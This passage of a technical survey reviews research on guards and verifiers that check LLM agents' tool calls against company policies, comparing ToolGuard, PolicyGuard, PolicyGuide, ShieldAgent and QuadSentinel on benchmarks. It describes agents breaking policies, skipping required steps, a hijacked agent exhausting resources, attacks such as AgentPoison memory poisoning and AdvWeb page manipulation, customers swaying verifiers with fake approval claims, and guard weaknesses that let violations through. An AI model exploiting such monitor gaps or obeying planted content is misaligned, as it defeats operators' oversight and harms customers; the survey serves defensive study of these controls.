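    check_unused(booking, api)
    check_eligible(booking, chat, api)
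    check_confirmed(chat, booking)

def check_eligible(booking, chat, api):
    if hours_since(booking.created_at) <= 24:
        return
    if airline_cancelled(booking, api):
        return
    if booking.cabin == "business":
        return
    if booking.insurance == "yes" and covered_reason(chat):
        return
    raise PolicyViolation("No ground for cancelling applies to this booking.")
```

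Each check raises an error if it fails, and the agent receives the error text so that it can revise its plan. The cancellation goes ahead only if all four checks pass.

With this layout, splitting rules at the word "or" is risky. The code above works because all four grounds for cancelling are inside `check_eligible`. If the mapper put the 24-hour window and the insurance rule into separate functions, and neither function repeated the other's exceptions, the guard would require both and refuse customers who qualify under only one. The generated tests might well miss this error, because each one targets a single rule. GPT-4o's grouping score of 0.83 suggests that passages that belong together usually stay together, but not always.

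The functions `covered_reason` and `check_confirmed` have to interpret what a customer typed, which takes either keyword matching or another language model. Keyword matching fails when the customer phrases things differently, and a guard that calls a model is no longer deterministic.

One of the researchers wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change data, and another reviewed them. Given the human mapping, GPT-4.1 wrote guards that passed 82% of the tests on average, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 80% and GPT-4o only 31%. When GPT-4.1 worked from the mapping that GPT-4o had generated, its guards passed 75%. On these tests, errors in the guard code lowered the pass rate more than errors in the mapping.

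The guards failed more often on tests where they should have allowed the call. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated code that kept guards from finishing. These failures block customers' legitimate requests.

### What the guards did for the agent

The researchers then gave an agent the fully generated guards and ran it ten times on each of the 22 airline tasks with forbidden requests. Its pass^1 rose from 0.450 to 0.685 and its pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. The guards raised 217 alerts across 100 of the 220 runs. Asking the agent to reconsider the whole policy before each action had produced 786 alerts and almost no improvement, but those alerts were only advice.

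A guard that blocked every call would also do well on tasks like these. The researchers left out the other 28 airline tasks, so their result does not measure over-blocking, even though the failed tests had suggested it. The benchmark also has known problems in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, and *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be unrelated to the guards.

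ToolGuard has since become available to developers through Langflow (2026), a visual editor for building agents. Developers generate the guards in one mode, inspect the code, and switch to a second mode that reuses it. Langflow recommends writing each policy as a single self-contained rule that a program can check from the tool's arguments or from stored data. Its example is a clinic where only Gold customers get a 10% discount on appointments. Developers who follow this advice do most of the extraction by hand before ToolGuard generates the guards.

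### Keeping the rules as text

A language model can also apply extracted rules while the agent runs, without any code. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tried this on two in-house business applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, the team that handles threats to a company's systems. They used design documents and prompts taken from the applications' code as source texts. A model picks out the sentences that limit what the application may accept or produce, sorts them into allowed and forbidden inputs and outputs, and attaches examples. A second model checks the result.

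The rules and examples then become the prompt for a classifier, which labels each message to or from the agent as allowed or not and gives a reason. Other software uses the label to allow the message, block it or raise an alert. The classifier labels messages as a whole, so no rule is attached to a particular tool.

The best model, OpenAI's o1, found only 53% of the requirements in policies written by security engineers for the human resources application, and 19% for the security one. No other model found more than 18% for either. Both sets of rules still went into use after the engineers made "minimal changes". Unless those changes added the missing requirements, the rules in use probably had large gaps.

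Kholkar and Ahuja tested enforcement on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% of them correctly, while the small model Gemma 1B classified 32% to 42% correctly, which is worse than random guessing. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that the GPT-4o result is useful as a first line of defence. But overall accuracy does not show how many of the errors were missed violations and how many were blocked legitimate requests, and a check that is wrong more than a quarter of the time is a weak safeguard for a tool that moves money.

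*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second model, the verifier, between the agent and the tools that change data. Before deployment, a language model separates the tools that change data from those that only read it, and writes a checklist for each one that changes data. Another model compares the checklists with the policy and edits them. One item for the booking tool requires that the agent has offered travel insurance and that the customer has answered yes or no.

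When the agent proposes a change, the verifier receives the call, the conversation, the checklist and the original policy text. It marks each item as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and sends the agent a short message listing what is missing. The policy text overrides the checklist, so an unmet item does not automatically block the call. The prompt also instructs the verifier to rely only on facts returned by tools, not on the customer's claims.

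Kang and colleagues audited the airline checklists by hand. They divided the policy into 43 atomic requirements and found that the checklists stated 34 exactly, stated eight partly or too strictly, and missed one, which forbids changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. They also checked the 48 checklist items against the policy and found two with no basis in it and three that were stricter than it. The checklist also gave Gold members in business class three free bags when the policy allows four. The researchers were judging their own system, but they compared what the rules require, which the scores for ToolGuard's mapper do not do.

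### ToolGuard and PolicyGuard on the same tasks

Kang and colleagues ran both systems on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the revised benchmark. The agent should refuse a forbidden request in 24 of the tasks and carry out a permitted change in the other 26. ToolGuard used a human-made mapping and guards written by GPT 5.4. The scores below are pass^4.

| Agent | Check | Forbidden requests | Permitted changes | All tasks |
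|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 0.750 | 0.192 | 0.460 |
| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 0.875 | 0.192 | 0.520 |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.580 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.580 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.750 | 0.231 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 0.792 | 0.115 | 0.440 |
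| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 1.000 | 0.231 | 0.600 |

ToolGuard made all three agents better at refusing, but it made two of them much worse at serving customers with legitimate requests. GPT 5.4's score stayed at 0.192, but its success rate in a single attempt at a permitted change fell from 0.433 to 0.212, as Kang and colleagues show in their later paper on PolicyGuide.

With PolicyGuard, all three agents refused all 24 forbidden requests in all four attempts. Across the three agents, 13 unreliable results became reliable and none got worse. On permitted changes, seven results improved and five got worse, which could easily be chance. The benefit was largely confined to the airline domain. GPT 5.4's overall pass^4 rose only from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom.

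With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard blocked 41% of the calls that the agent attempted on permitted tasks, compared with 74% for ToolGuard. Some of those blocks were correct, since an agent can skip a confirmation before making a permitted change. PolicyGuard's message names the missing step, which the agent can usually then complete. ToolGuard returns a fixed error text, after which the agents often just tried again.

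It is unclear how far these results apply to guard code in general. ToolGuard's paper lists the conversation among a guard's inputs. Kang and colleagues state that its guards receive no conversation history, but their later paper states that ToolGuard can use it. If the version they ran did not receive the conversation, a guard for the confirmation rule could only leave the rule unenforced or block every call. A better implementation might block far fewer calls.

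### What suits code and what suits a checklist

Kang and colleagues class 29 of the airline's 43 requirements (67%) as impossible to check from the arguments of a call alone. Code can check more than this figure suggests, because ten of the 29 need only a lookup, such as whether the customer has flown a segment, and ToolGuard's guards can do lookups. The other 19, or 44% of the total, depend on something the agent or the customer said.

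For those 19, better programming doesn't help a guard that can't see the conversation. Let Y be 1 if a call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be the call, H everything that happened before it, and p the probability of compliance given both. The best prediction from A alone has an expected squared error of

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the error that would remain if the guard had all the information. The second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose an agent makes identical booking calls, half after a confirmation and half without one. Then p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.25, the error of a guard that outputs 50% every time.

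An experiment supports this. The researchers hid the dialogue from a verifier that used the policy text without a checklist, but still showed it the tool calls and results. None of the 104 runs on permitted tasks succeeded, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the dialogue.

Code is the better choice when the facts are in a database. It gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can read and test it before it affects any customer. PolicyGuard's verifier interprets the policy afresh at every call and makes some mistakes that a simple program would avoid. In one run, it accepted the agent's statement that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and the booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another, it rejected a customer's confirmation, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", because it was not the literal answer "yes".

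Customers can also influence a verifier through what they write. When simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had already approved their request, GPT 5.4's pass^4 on forbidden requests fell from 1.000 to 0.875 with PolicyGuard in place. A function that reads the booking date from the database is not affected by such claims.

ToolGuard's code needs no extra model call, but it was cheaper than PolicyGuard with only one of the three agents. With GPT 5.4, 200 airline runs cost $10.83 without a check, $11.67 with ToolGuard and $13.08 with PolicyGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard cost more than PolicyGuard, at $58.76 against $50.26, and it also cost more with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrongly blocked agents keep talking and retrying, which adds to the token bill. PolicyGuard is slow, though, adding between 13 and 45 seconds to the average task.

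Keeping the rules as text can also limit the harm from extraction errors. A verifier that has the source text can overrule a faulty checklist item, whereas a compiled guard enforces the error until someone edits the code. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed the original policy from the verifier's prompt and let any unmet checklist item block the call. GPT 5.4's single-attempt success rate on permitted changes fell from 0.442 to 0.288. Because they made both changes at once, the effect of each is unknown, but the drop is consistent with the audit, which found that most of the checklist's errors were on the strict side.

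For this airline, a sensible design would use code for the 24 requirements that depend on arguments and lookups, and a verifier for the 19 that depend on the conversation. Kang and colleagues mention that the two could be combined but did not test the combination.

### Required actions that the agent leaves out

Checking each tool call separately can miss a violation spread over several calls. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break a policy even though every step passes its own check. For example, if a manager must approve refunds above $500, three refunds of $200 each would pass a guard that checks only the amount in the current call. A guard could add earlier refunds to the current one if the extracted rule refers to the total.

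Omissions are harder to catch because ToolGuard and PolicyGuard run only when the agent proposes a tool call. If the policy entitles a customer to a cancellation and the agent refuses, neither guard runs, and Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge that ToolGuard does not detect this. The telecom policy in τ²-bench imposes many duties to act. After taking payment for an overdue bill, the agent must verify that the bill's status has changed to paid before telling the customer. After lifting a suspension, it must tell the customer to restart the phone.

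In their work on PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues found that 27 of the 50 telecom requirements prescribe an action at a particular point in a sequence, compared with two of the 43 airline requirements and one of the 28 shop requirements.

They also prove that a verifier can keep every conversation valid only if it runs before each possible first deviation, even if it never errs and the agent cannot ignore its verdicts. A partial conversation is valid if the agent can still complete it in line with the policy, and a first deviation is the agent's action that makes a valid conversation invalid. An omission counts as a deviation because the agent does something else when the required step is due, such as telling the customer that the bill is settled without having verified it. A check on tool calls comes too late when the deviation is an ordinary message.

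PolicyGuide therefore extracts a graph of the whole procedure. A language model identifies the types of request, the steps each one needs and their order, then joins them into one graph per domain. The airline graph has 158 nodes and the telecom graph has 127. Each node specifies an actor, an expected action and a condition for moving on. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs.

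Before the agent answers a customer's message, a verifier starts at each open request's last recorded position in the graph and moves forward until it reaches a step that has not happened. It then instructs the agent to take that step. If the agent tries to book a flight straight away, the verifier sends it back to ask for the customer's ID, then to load the customer's profile, and so on through the procedure. Ordinary code stores the position, so progress does not depend on the model's memory.

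With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.193 to 0.614 in telecom and from 0.460 to 0.620 in airline. In retail, where requirements rarely depend on sequence, it rose from 0.596 to 0.614, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another test, on 40 telecom tasks, measured the effects of the graph and the verifier separately and together. The unguided agent scored 0.250. It scored 0.325 with the graph in its own prompt, and 0.350 with a verifier that had the policy text but no graph. With both the graph and the verifier it scored 0.675, so most of the gain came from combining them.

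A run can skip a required step and still end with the correct result. Two of the researchers therefore listed the steps that the telecom policy requires, in order, and checked 160 runs per system against the list.

| System | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuide more than tripled the number of fully correct runs, but in 52 runs the agent reached the right outcome despite skipping a required step or taking it out of order. Of the 18 runs that failed outright, ten ended because the verifier instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a human when the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent announced a transfer but never called the transfer tool, an omission that occurred between two of the verifier's checks.

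PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message and then lets the agent retry, so it is also not a guard in the strict sense. When Kang and colleagues forced ten repeats of a forbidden call at each of 13 saved points, all 130 calls went through. On the airline's forbidden requests, PolicyGuide's pass^4 was 0.917, below PolicyGuard's 1.000. Tasks took more than five times as long with PolicyGuide, and its verifier added between $0.34 and $0.56 to the cost of each one. An airline that used it to keep agents on procedure would still need a binding guard on the tools that cancel bookings and pay out money.

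## Building weighted rule circuits from policy documents

ToolGuard's compiled checks enforce a misread rule as firmly as a correct one. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also turns policy text into logical rules, but it gives each rule a weight so that rules that may be wrong or unimportant have less influence. All the rules that concern one action, such as deleting data, form a "probabilistic rule circuit". When the agent proposes that action, ShieldAgent works out which rules the action would break, combines their weights into a probability and compares the result with a threshold.

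Chen and colleagues designed the system for agents that operate websites, so an action may be a click or a form entry as well as a tool call. They intend its rules to come from regulations such as the EU AI Act and company policies such as the public handbook of the software firm GitLab.

### From a handbook to formulas

GPT-4o first copies each policy into a record with four fields. One published record comes from GitLab's acceptable use policy:

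| Field | Entry, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| Policy description | Users must not access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation |
| Application scope | All GitLab and user data handled through GitLab's services |
| Term definition | Confidential information: unauthorised access, modification or dissemination of protected data |
| Reference | The acceptable use policy in the handbook |

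The prompt instructs GPT-4o to copy the original wording and to leave the definition or the scope empty if it is unclear. Copying makes the model less likely to add a duty that isn't in the source, as the Policy→Tests pipeline did with Article 10(5) of the AI Act. The definition in this record is still wrong, because it lists things people might do to confidential information without specifying which information is confidential. A guard would have to guess.

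A second prompt translates the record into one or more rules. In the paper's notation a rule is a tuple, r = [P_r, T_r, φ_r, t_r], where P_r is the set of predicates, T_r the constraint in plain English, φ_r the formula and t_r the type of rule. The formula is in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to the usual AND, OR and NOT. The published formula for the GitLab record needs only the usual ones:

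`(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user) IMPLIES NOT delete_data`

This rule covers deletion, but the policy also forbids unauthorised access, modification and dissemination. Those would need their own rules, which Chen and colleagues don't show. In a second example, a policy against creating, sharing or helping to distribute illegal content has become a rule only about creating it. A third example lists "empirical_policy" as its source instead of a section of the handbook, so some rules apparently didn't come from the document.

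There are two types of rule. Action rules, like the one above, restrict something the agent does. Physical rules connect facts about the situation, for example that a dataset with private information belongs to GitLab's "red data" class.

The translation prompt itself contains a mistake. It instructs GPT-4o to express "only authorized users can access personal data" as

`(is_authorized AND has_legitimate_need) IMPLIES access_personal_data`

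An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If an unauthorised user opens the data, the left side is false, so the rule holds and the guard detects no violation. Only an authorised user with a legitimate need who does not open the data can break this rule. The faithful version is `access_personal_data IMPLIES is_authorized`, which omits legitimate need because the sentence about authorised users never mentioned it. All three published example rules have the implication in the right direction, so GPT-4o does not always repeat the error in the model answer, but nobody has reported how often it does.

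### Refining and pruning

Chen and colleagues expect the first draft of the rules to have faults, so they repair it by alternating between two stages. In the refinement stage, GPT-4o checks whether each predicate is observable by the guard, concrete and limited to a single fact, then rewrites, splits or removes those that fail. Checking every rule takes many model calls, so the system can start with the rules that appear vaguest on a score that takes little compute.

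An embedding model turns each predicate into a vector. A predicate's vagueness score is its average similarity to the k most similar predicates of the same type, and a rule's score is the highest among its predicates. With k = 2, a predicate whose similarities to the others of its type are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.8.

This assumes that concrete predicates tend to differ from one another. That may hold on average, but the score measures similarity, not vagueness. `refund_over_500` and `refund_over_1000` are both precise but would score as vague because they look alike. `has_suitable_safeguards` is vague but could score as clear if no other predicate resembles it. If the refinement budget runs out early, vague predicates of this kind stay in the rule set.

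Because refinement works on one rule at a time, it can produce duplicates and contradictions. The pruning stage therefore clusters similar predicates across the whole set, and GPT-4o merges those it classifies as redundant, together with their rules. The two stages repeat until neither changes anything or the budget runs out. Human experts can then optionally review the result.

Chen and colleagues chart the number of rules and predicates extracted from the GitLab handbook after each stage, along with GPT-4o's rating of how vague the rules are. GPT-4o also wrote and revised the rules, so its rating may not be impartial, and even an impartial vagueness rating would not show whether the rules match the handbook. The paper does not compare the extracted rules with rules that people wrote from the same document, so it does not report how faithful the rules are or how much of the handbook they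 cover.

### One circuit per action

Checking every rule before every action would be slow, so the system groups related rules. It links two state predicates if they appear in the same rule or have similar vectors, then applies spectral clustering, which finds tightly connected groups in a graph. Rules that share a group of predicates stay together. An action's circuit consists of the rules in every group that contains a rule about that action. When the agent tries to delete data, the guard evaluates the deletion circuit and skips the rules about purchases.

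A language model plans how to check whether each predicate in the circuit is true. It can search the record of the agent's earlier steps, ask a small fine-tuned model a yes-or-no question, call a content moderation service, or run code that checks a formula. The guard stores plans that worked and reuses them as examples for similar actions.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilistic part comes from *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), a method for judging whether text sent to or written by a language model is unsafe. Separate classifiers estimate the probability that the text falls into categories such as self-harm or violence. People write weighted rules that connect the categories, for example that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm, and that self-harm is unsafe.

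A Markov logic network combines the two. It considers every "possible world", meaning every combination of true and false for the categories and for the verdict "unsafe", and gives each world x a score:

F(x) = (product of the classifiers' probabilities for x) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that x satisfies)

The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the worlds in which it is unsafe, divided by the total score of all worlds. Suppose one classifier gives self-harm a probability of 0.9, another gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5, and the rule that self-harm is unsafe has a weight of 2. The scores of worlds that satisfy the rule are multiplied by e², about 7.4. The world with self-harm and a safe verdict breaks the rule, so its score is not multiplied, and the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

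With n predicates there are 2ⁿ worlds, so Kang and Li grouped related categories and processed one group at a time. Splitting twenty predicates into four groups of five, for example, reduces the number of combinations from about a million to 128. In their tests, grouping cut logical inference time to 6% of what it had been, with almost no loss of quality. The area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six datasets, was 0.869 with the rules and 0.816 for a baseline that took the highest score from the same classifiers. Kang and Li named the human effort of writing the rules as a limitation, which ShieldAgent's extraction step is meant to remove.

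ShieldAgent makes one more change that matters for the result. It sets every state predicate to true or false before the calculation, so the classifiers' probabilities disappear from the formula:

P(act) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules satisfied if the agent acts) / Z

P(not act) has the same form with the action switched off, and Z makes the two add up to 1. The guard allows the action if

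P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold set by the operator. Comparing the two options gives fewer false alarms, Chen and colleagues argue, than putting a threshold on P(act) directly, whose absolute value is unstable.

Chen and colleagues include physical rules, such as "private data is red data", because the guard sometimes gets a predicate wrong and such a rule could expose the error. This works in R²-Guard, where a confident prediction from one classifier can change an unsure prediction from another. But ShieldAgent's formula holds the facts fixed, so a physical rule has the same truth value whether or not the agent acts, and its weight cancels out of the comparison.

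### A deletion worked through

Suppose a company's circuit for deleting a customer's records has two rules. The customer must have confirmed the deletion (weight 2.0), and a backup must exist (weight 0.5). Doing nothing breaks neither rule, so it always scores e^2.5. Deleting with a backup but without confirmation satisfies only the backup rule and scores e^0.5. P(act) is then 0.12 and P(not act) is 0.88, a difference of −0.76.

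| Situation | Weight of broken rules | P(act) − P(not act) | ε = −0.1 | ε = −0.5 | ε = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, with backup | 0 | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Confirmed, no backup | 0.5 | −0.24 | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Unconfirmed, with backup | 2.0 | −0.76 | Block | Block | Allow |
| Unconfirmed, no backup | 2.5 | −0.85 | Block | Block | Block |

With ε at −0.5, the agent can break the backup rule every time it deletes something. At −0.8 it can also delete records without asking, as long as a backup exists.

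When all the rules in a circuit are prohibitions, as here, the difference equals −tanh(B/2), where B is the total weight of the broken rules. The guard therefore blocks an action when B is too high. At ε = −0.5 the limit on B is ln 3, or about 1.10, so an agent could break two rules of weight 0.5 at once without being blocked, but not three.

When ε is 0, the guard blocks any action that breaks a rule with a positive weight, regardless of the weight's size. Any ε above 0 would block even the deletion that satisfies both rules. Chen and colleagues recommend a higher ε where safety is more critical, but they don't report the value they used in their experiments.

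A rule that requires an action can push the difference above zero. Suppose the circuit also has a rule, with weight 3.0, that the agent must delete the records of a customer who has a legal right to erasure. For such a customer, deleting without confirmation but with a backup satisfies rules with a total weight of 3.5, while waiting satisfies rules with a total weight of 2.5. The difference is +0.46, so the guard permits the deletion at any of the three thresholds. The formula only compares acting now with not acting now, so it leaves out the option of asking for confirmation first and then deleting, which a lawyer might well prefer.

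The faulty model answer in the translation prompt shows the effect of reversing a rule. If an unauthorised user asks to open personal data, the reversed rule holds whether or not the agent opens the data, so the difference is 0, the same as for a fully compliant action.

### Learning the weights

The weights start out random. The system then adjusts them on actions that carry a label, y = 1 for safe and y = −1 for unsafe, by minimising the average of

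max(0, −y × [P(act) − P(not act)])

The labels can come from real interactions or from simulated data, an option ShieldAgent adopts from R²-Guard. Chen and colleagues call the loss a hinge loss.

For the deletion circuit, the formula gives a loss of 0.24 when a confirmed deletion without a backup is labeled safe, and training lowers the weight of the backup rule, as intended. But an unconfirmed deletion labeled unsafe has a loss of 0 because the difference is already negative, and the loss would still be 0 if the confirmation rule had a weight of 0.01. In a circuit made up of prohibitions with positive weights, unsafe examples therefore don't change the weights, so training can weaken rules that safe actions break but can't strengthen rules that stop unsafe actions. A rule that no safe example breaks keeps its random starting weight.

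Hinge losses usually avoid this with a margin, which here would require unsafe actions to score below some negative value such as −0.5, but the published formula has none. Chen and colleagues also report no test with the learned weights removed, so it is unclear how much the weights contribute to the results.

### Should an extracted rule be soft?

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for soft rules. Some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and rules differ in importance, so treating them all as absolute could block many legitimate actions. The first reason is persuasive because extraction often goes wrong. If GPT-4o turns "do not share customer data without authorisation" into "do not share customer data", a strict guard stops every authorised transfer, whereas training on a few permitted transfers would reduce the rule's weight until it no longer blocked them.

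Weighting treats a binding legal duty as a preference. A hospital that discloses health information for a purpose the HIPAA Privacy Rule does not permit has broken the law, even if its software gives that rule a low weight. An operator also cannot tell from a low weight alone why it is low. The rule may misstate its source, it may be correct but seldom matter, or the people who labelled the training data may have overlooked violations. The operator would want to delete a misstated rule but enforce one whose violations were overlooked.

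Chen and colleagues describe an absolute rule as one with infinite weight, so a company could fix the weights of the rules that its lawyers have checked and train only the rest. The guard also returns a list of broken rules with its verdict, so a company could send any action that breaks a listed rule to a person. The experiments include neither arrangement. Still, soft weights make most sense for rules that nobody has reviewed yet, and a rule that restates a legal prohibition should be reviewed soon.

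### The benchmark and the results

Chen and colleagues built ShieldAgent-Bench to test the guard. They wrote 960 instructions for web agents in six environments, including a shop, a forum, a GitLab site and customer management software, and recorded runs in which an agent followed all the policies. They then used two attacks to make the same agent violate the policies. AgentPoison plants misleading examples in the agent's memory, and AdvWeb hides manipulated elements in the web page. Human annotators reviewed each run's label and any policies it violated.

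The paper gives inconsistent sizes for its dataset. The abstract lists 3,000 pairs of instructions and runs, the introduction 2,000, and the main text 3,110 unsafe runs. A table in the appendix lists 1,555 unsafe and 1,555 safe runs, which add up to 3,110, so the main text probably reports the total as the number of unsafe runs by mistake.

Three baselines received the same policies. The first gave GPT-4o the whole policy in a single prompt. The second asked GPT-4o about each rule in turn and flagged the run as unsafe if it found any violation. The third was GuardAgent, by Xiang and colleagues, in which a language model writes checking code. The figures below are averages over the two kinds of attack.

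| Guard | Accuracy | False positives | Rule recall | GPT-4o queries per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

ShieldAgent is clearly the best of the four on accuracy, false positives and rule recall, but the size of its lead depends on the comparison. Chen and colleagues give the improvement as 11.3% in the abstract and 10.2% in the results section. The 11.3% figure matches the relative gain over the rule-by-rule baseline, a difference of about nine percentage points. ShieldAgent beat GuardAgent, which was slightly more accurate than that baseline, by eight points. The reported savings of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time are also relative to the rule-by-rule method,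 the slowest of the three.

The rule-by-rule baseline blocks on any violation and has by far the most false positives, which is some evidence in favor of soft rules. But the baseline also lacks ShieldAgent's tools for looking up facts, and either difference could explain the gap.

The paper does not report how many unsafe runs the guard missed. The table in the appendix indicates that half the runs were safe. If so, an accuracy of 91.1% and a false positive rate of 4.8% mean that the guard missed about 13% of the unsafe runs.

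On three existing benchmarks, ShieldAgent reached 91.1% accuracy on ST-WebAgentBench, which covers office tasks on the web, 94.1% on VWA-Adv, which manipulates text and images, and 86.9% on AgentHarm, a set of malicious requests. The best baseline scored 84.0%, 90.3% and 78.4%. The benchmarks came without policies or recorded runs, so Chen and colleagues added both. The caption of the detailed AgentHarm table states that its numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in an alternating pattern, with no reason given. The table therefore doesn't show the raw measurements, though changes this small don't affect the ranking.

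In another test, the guards checked each step a live agent took and gave feedback that the agent could use to correct itself. The score is the share of successfully completed tasks in which the agent complied with the policy.

| Environment | No guard | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
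| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

The improvement is large everywhere, and compliance on the GitLab site more than doubled. The agent still broke a policy in about half of its successful GitLab tasks and in more than a third of all successful tasks on average. Because the score leaves out failed tasks, it doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks the guard caused to fail.

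### Why 90% rule recall is not 90% of the policy

Rule recall is the share of a rule's actual violations that the guard reports, averaged over the rules. The high figure is good evidence that Chen and colleagues' verification works well. They also take it as evidence that their extraction works well, but it can't support that claim, because they designed each attack to make the agent violate at least one policy that the system had already extracted.

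Suppose a handbook contains 100 requirements and the extractor finds 60. If the attacks target only those 60 and the guard catches violations of 54, its rule recall is 54/60, or 90%. But an agent can violate the other 40 undetected, so the guard covers only 54% of the handbook's requirements. If the extractor had found only 30 requirements and the guard had caught violations of 27, the reported score would still be 90%. The gold set for Policy→Tests had a similar gap, because annotators saw only the clauses that the pipeline had selected.

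A rule that misstates its source causes the same problem. If the extractor drops an exception and the annotators work from the extracted policy, blocking an action the exception permits counts as a success. A fair test would need attacks on requirements that people picked from the original handbook without seeing the extractor's output.

### QuadSentinel: rules without weights

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) drops the weights. GPT-4o translates the policy into plain true-or-false formulas, such as NOT (`sensitive_info` AND `publish_content`), and the guard checks them before each action. It also checks messages between agents, which ShieldAgent does not monitor. The guard has four components. One updates the truth values of the predicates, another evaluates the formulas, a third keeps a threat score for each agent, and the fourth, a language model called the referee, decides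 whether to block.

The referee, a language model, restores the flexibility that the formulas had removed. It reviews any action that breaks a rule, and only it can block the action. If no rule is broken, the action goes ahead. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent tries to delete a temporary log file, and the guard wrongly marks the file as critical to the system. This makes the formula against deleting critical files false, but the referee considers the context and allows the deletion. A person later replaces the question "Is the file critical to system operation?" with a check of the file's folder, so the guard doesn't repeat the mistake. In another illustration, a hijacked agent creates thousands of empty files, and the guard allows it because no rule in the policy book covers exhausting the system's resources.

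In the full system, a small model makes the first ruling and GPT-4o reviews every refusal. An experiment on AgentHarm tested the effect of this review. With a single referee and no review, the guard caught all the harmful tasks but also blocked 34.1% of the harmless ones. With the review, it blocked only 2.3% of the harmless tasks but caught just 85.2% of the harmful ones. The percentages fit a test with 88 tasks of each kind, in which the review rescued 28 harmless tasks and let 13 harmful ones through. This supports Chen and colleagues' worry that strict enforcement blocks too much, but it also shows that leniency lets some harmful tasks through. That trade-off may be acceptable for a shop's assistant, but a bank would be unlikely to accept it for payments.

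Yang and colleagues report higher scores than ShieldAgent on two benchmarks. On ST-WebAgentBench, they report 93.6% accuracy against ShieldAgent's 91.1%, and 3.4% false positives against 4.4%. Both ShieldAgent figures, and those for GuardAgent, are identical to the ones in Chen and colleagues' paper, so Yang and colleagues appear to have copied them rather than measured them again. Chen and colleagues collected their own runs for 234 tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues judged a hand-checked subset of 256. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel guarded a team of cooperating agents, while the baselines guarded a single language model. A 2.5-point lead under such different conditions doesn't show whether weighted or unweighted rules work better.

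The comparison of running times is more informative. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel added 33% to the agents' running time, and ShieldAgent added 62%. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a flawed translation produces flawed rules, and they offer human review as an option. Like Chen and colleagues, they don't measure how often the translation is wrong.

### Putting the uncertainty into the facts

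Both a rule and the facts it depends on can be uncertain. ShieldAgent discards uncertainty about the facts when it sets each predicate to true or false. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) takes the opposite approach, using strict rules and assigning probabilities to the facts. The guard then computes the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with those probabilities.

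In their example, an agent redacts sensitive details from one file, merges it with a second file and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the first file still contains sensitive details after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

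But the events may be related. If the tool fails on exactly the kind of data that the first file contains, that file leaks with probability 0.1. If the first file also never leaks when the second file is sensitive, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more would then block this one, although it would have allowed it under the first calculation, which treated the events as unrelated. Similarly, when an agent runs one redaction tool twice, multiplying the failure rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true risk may still be 10%.

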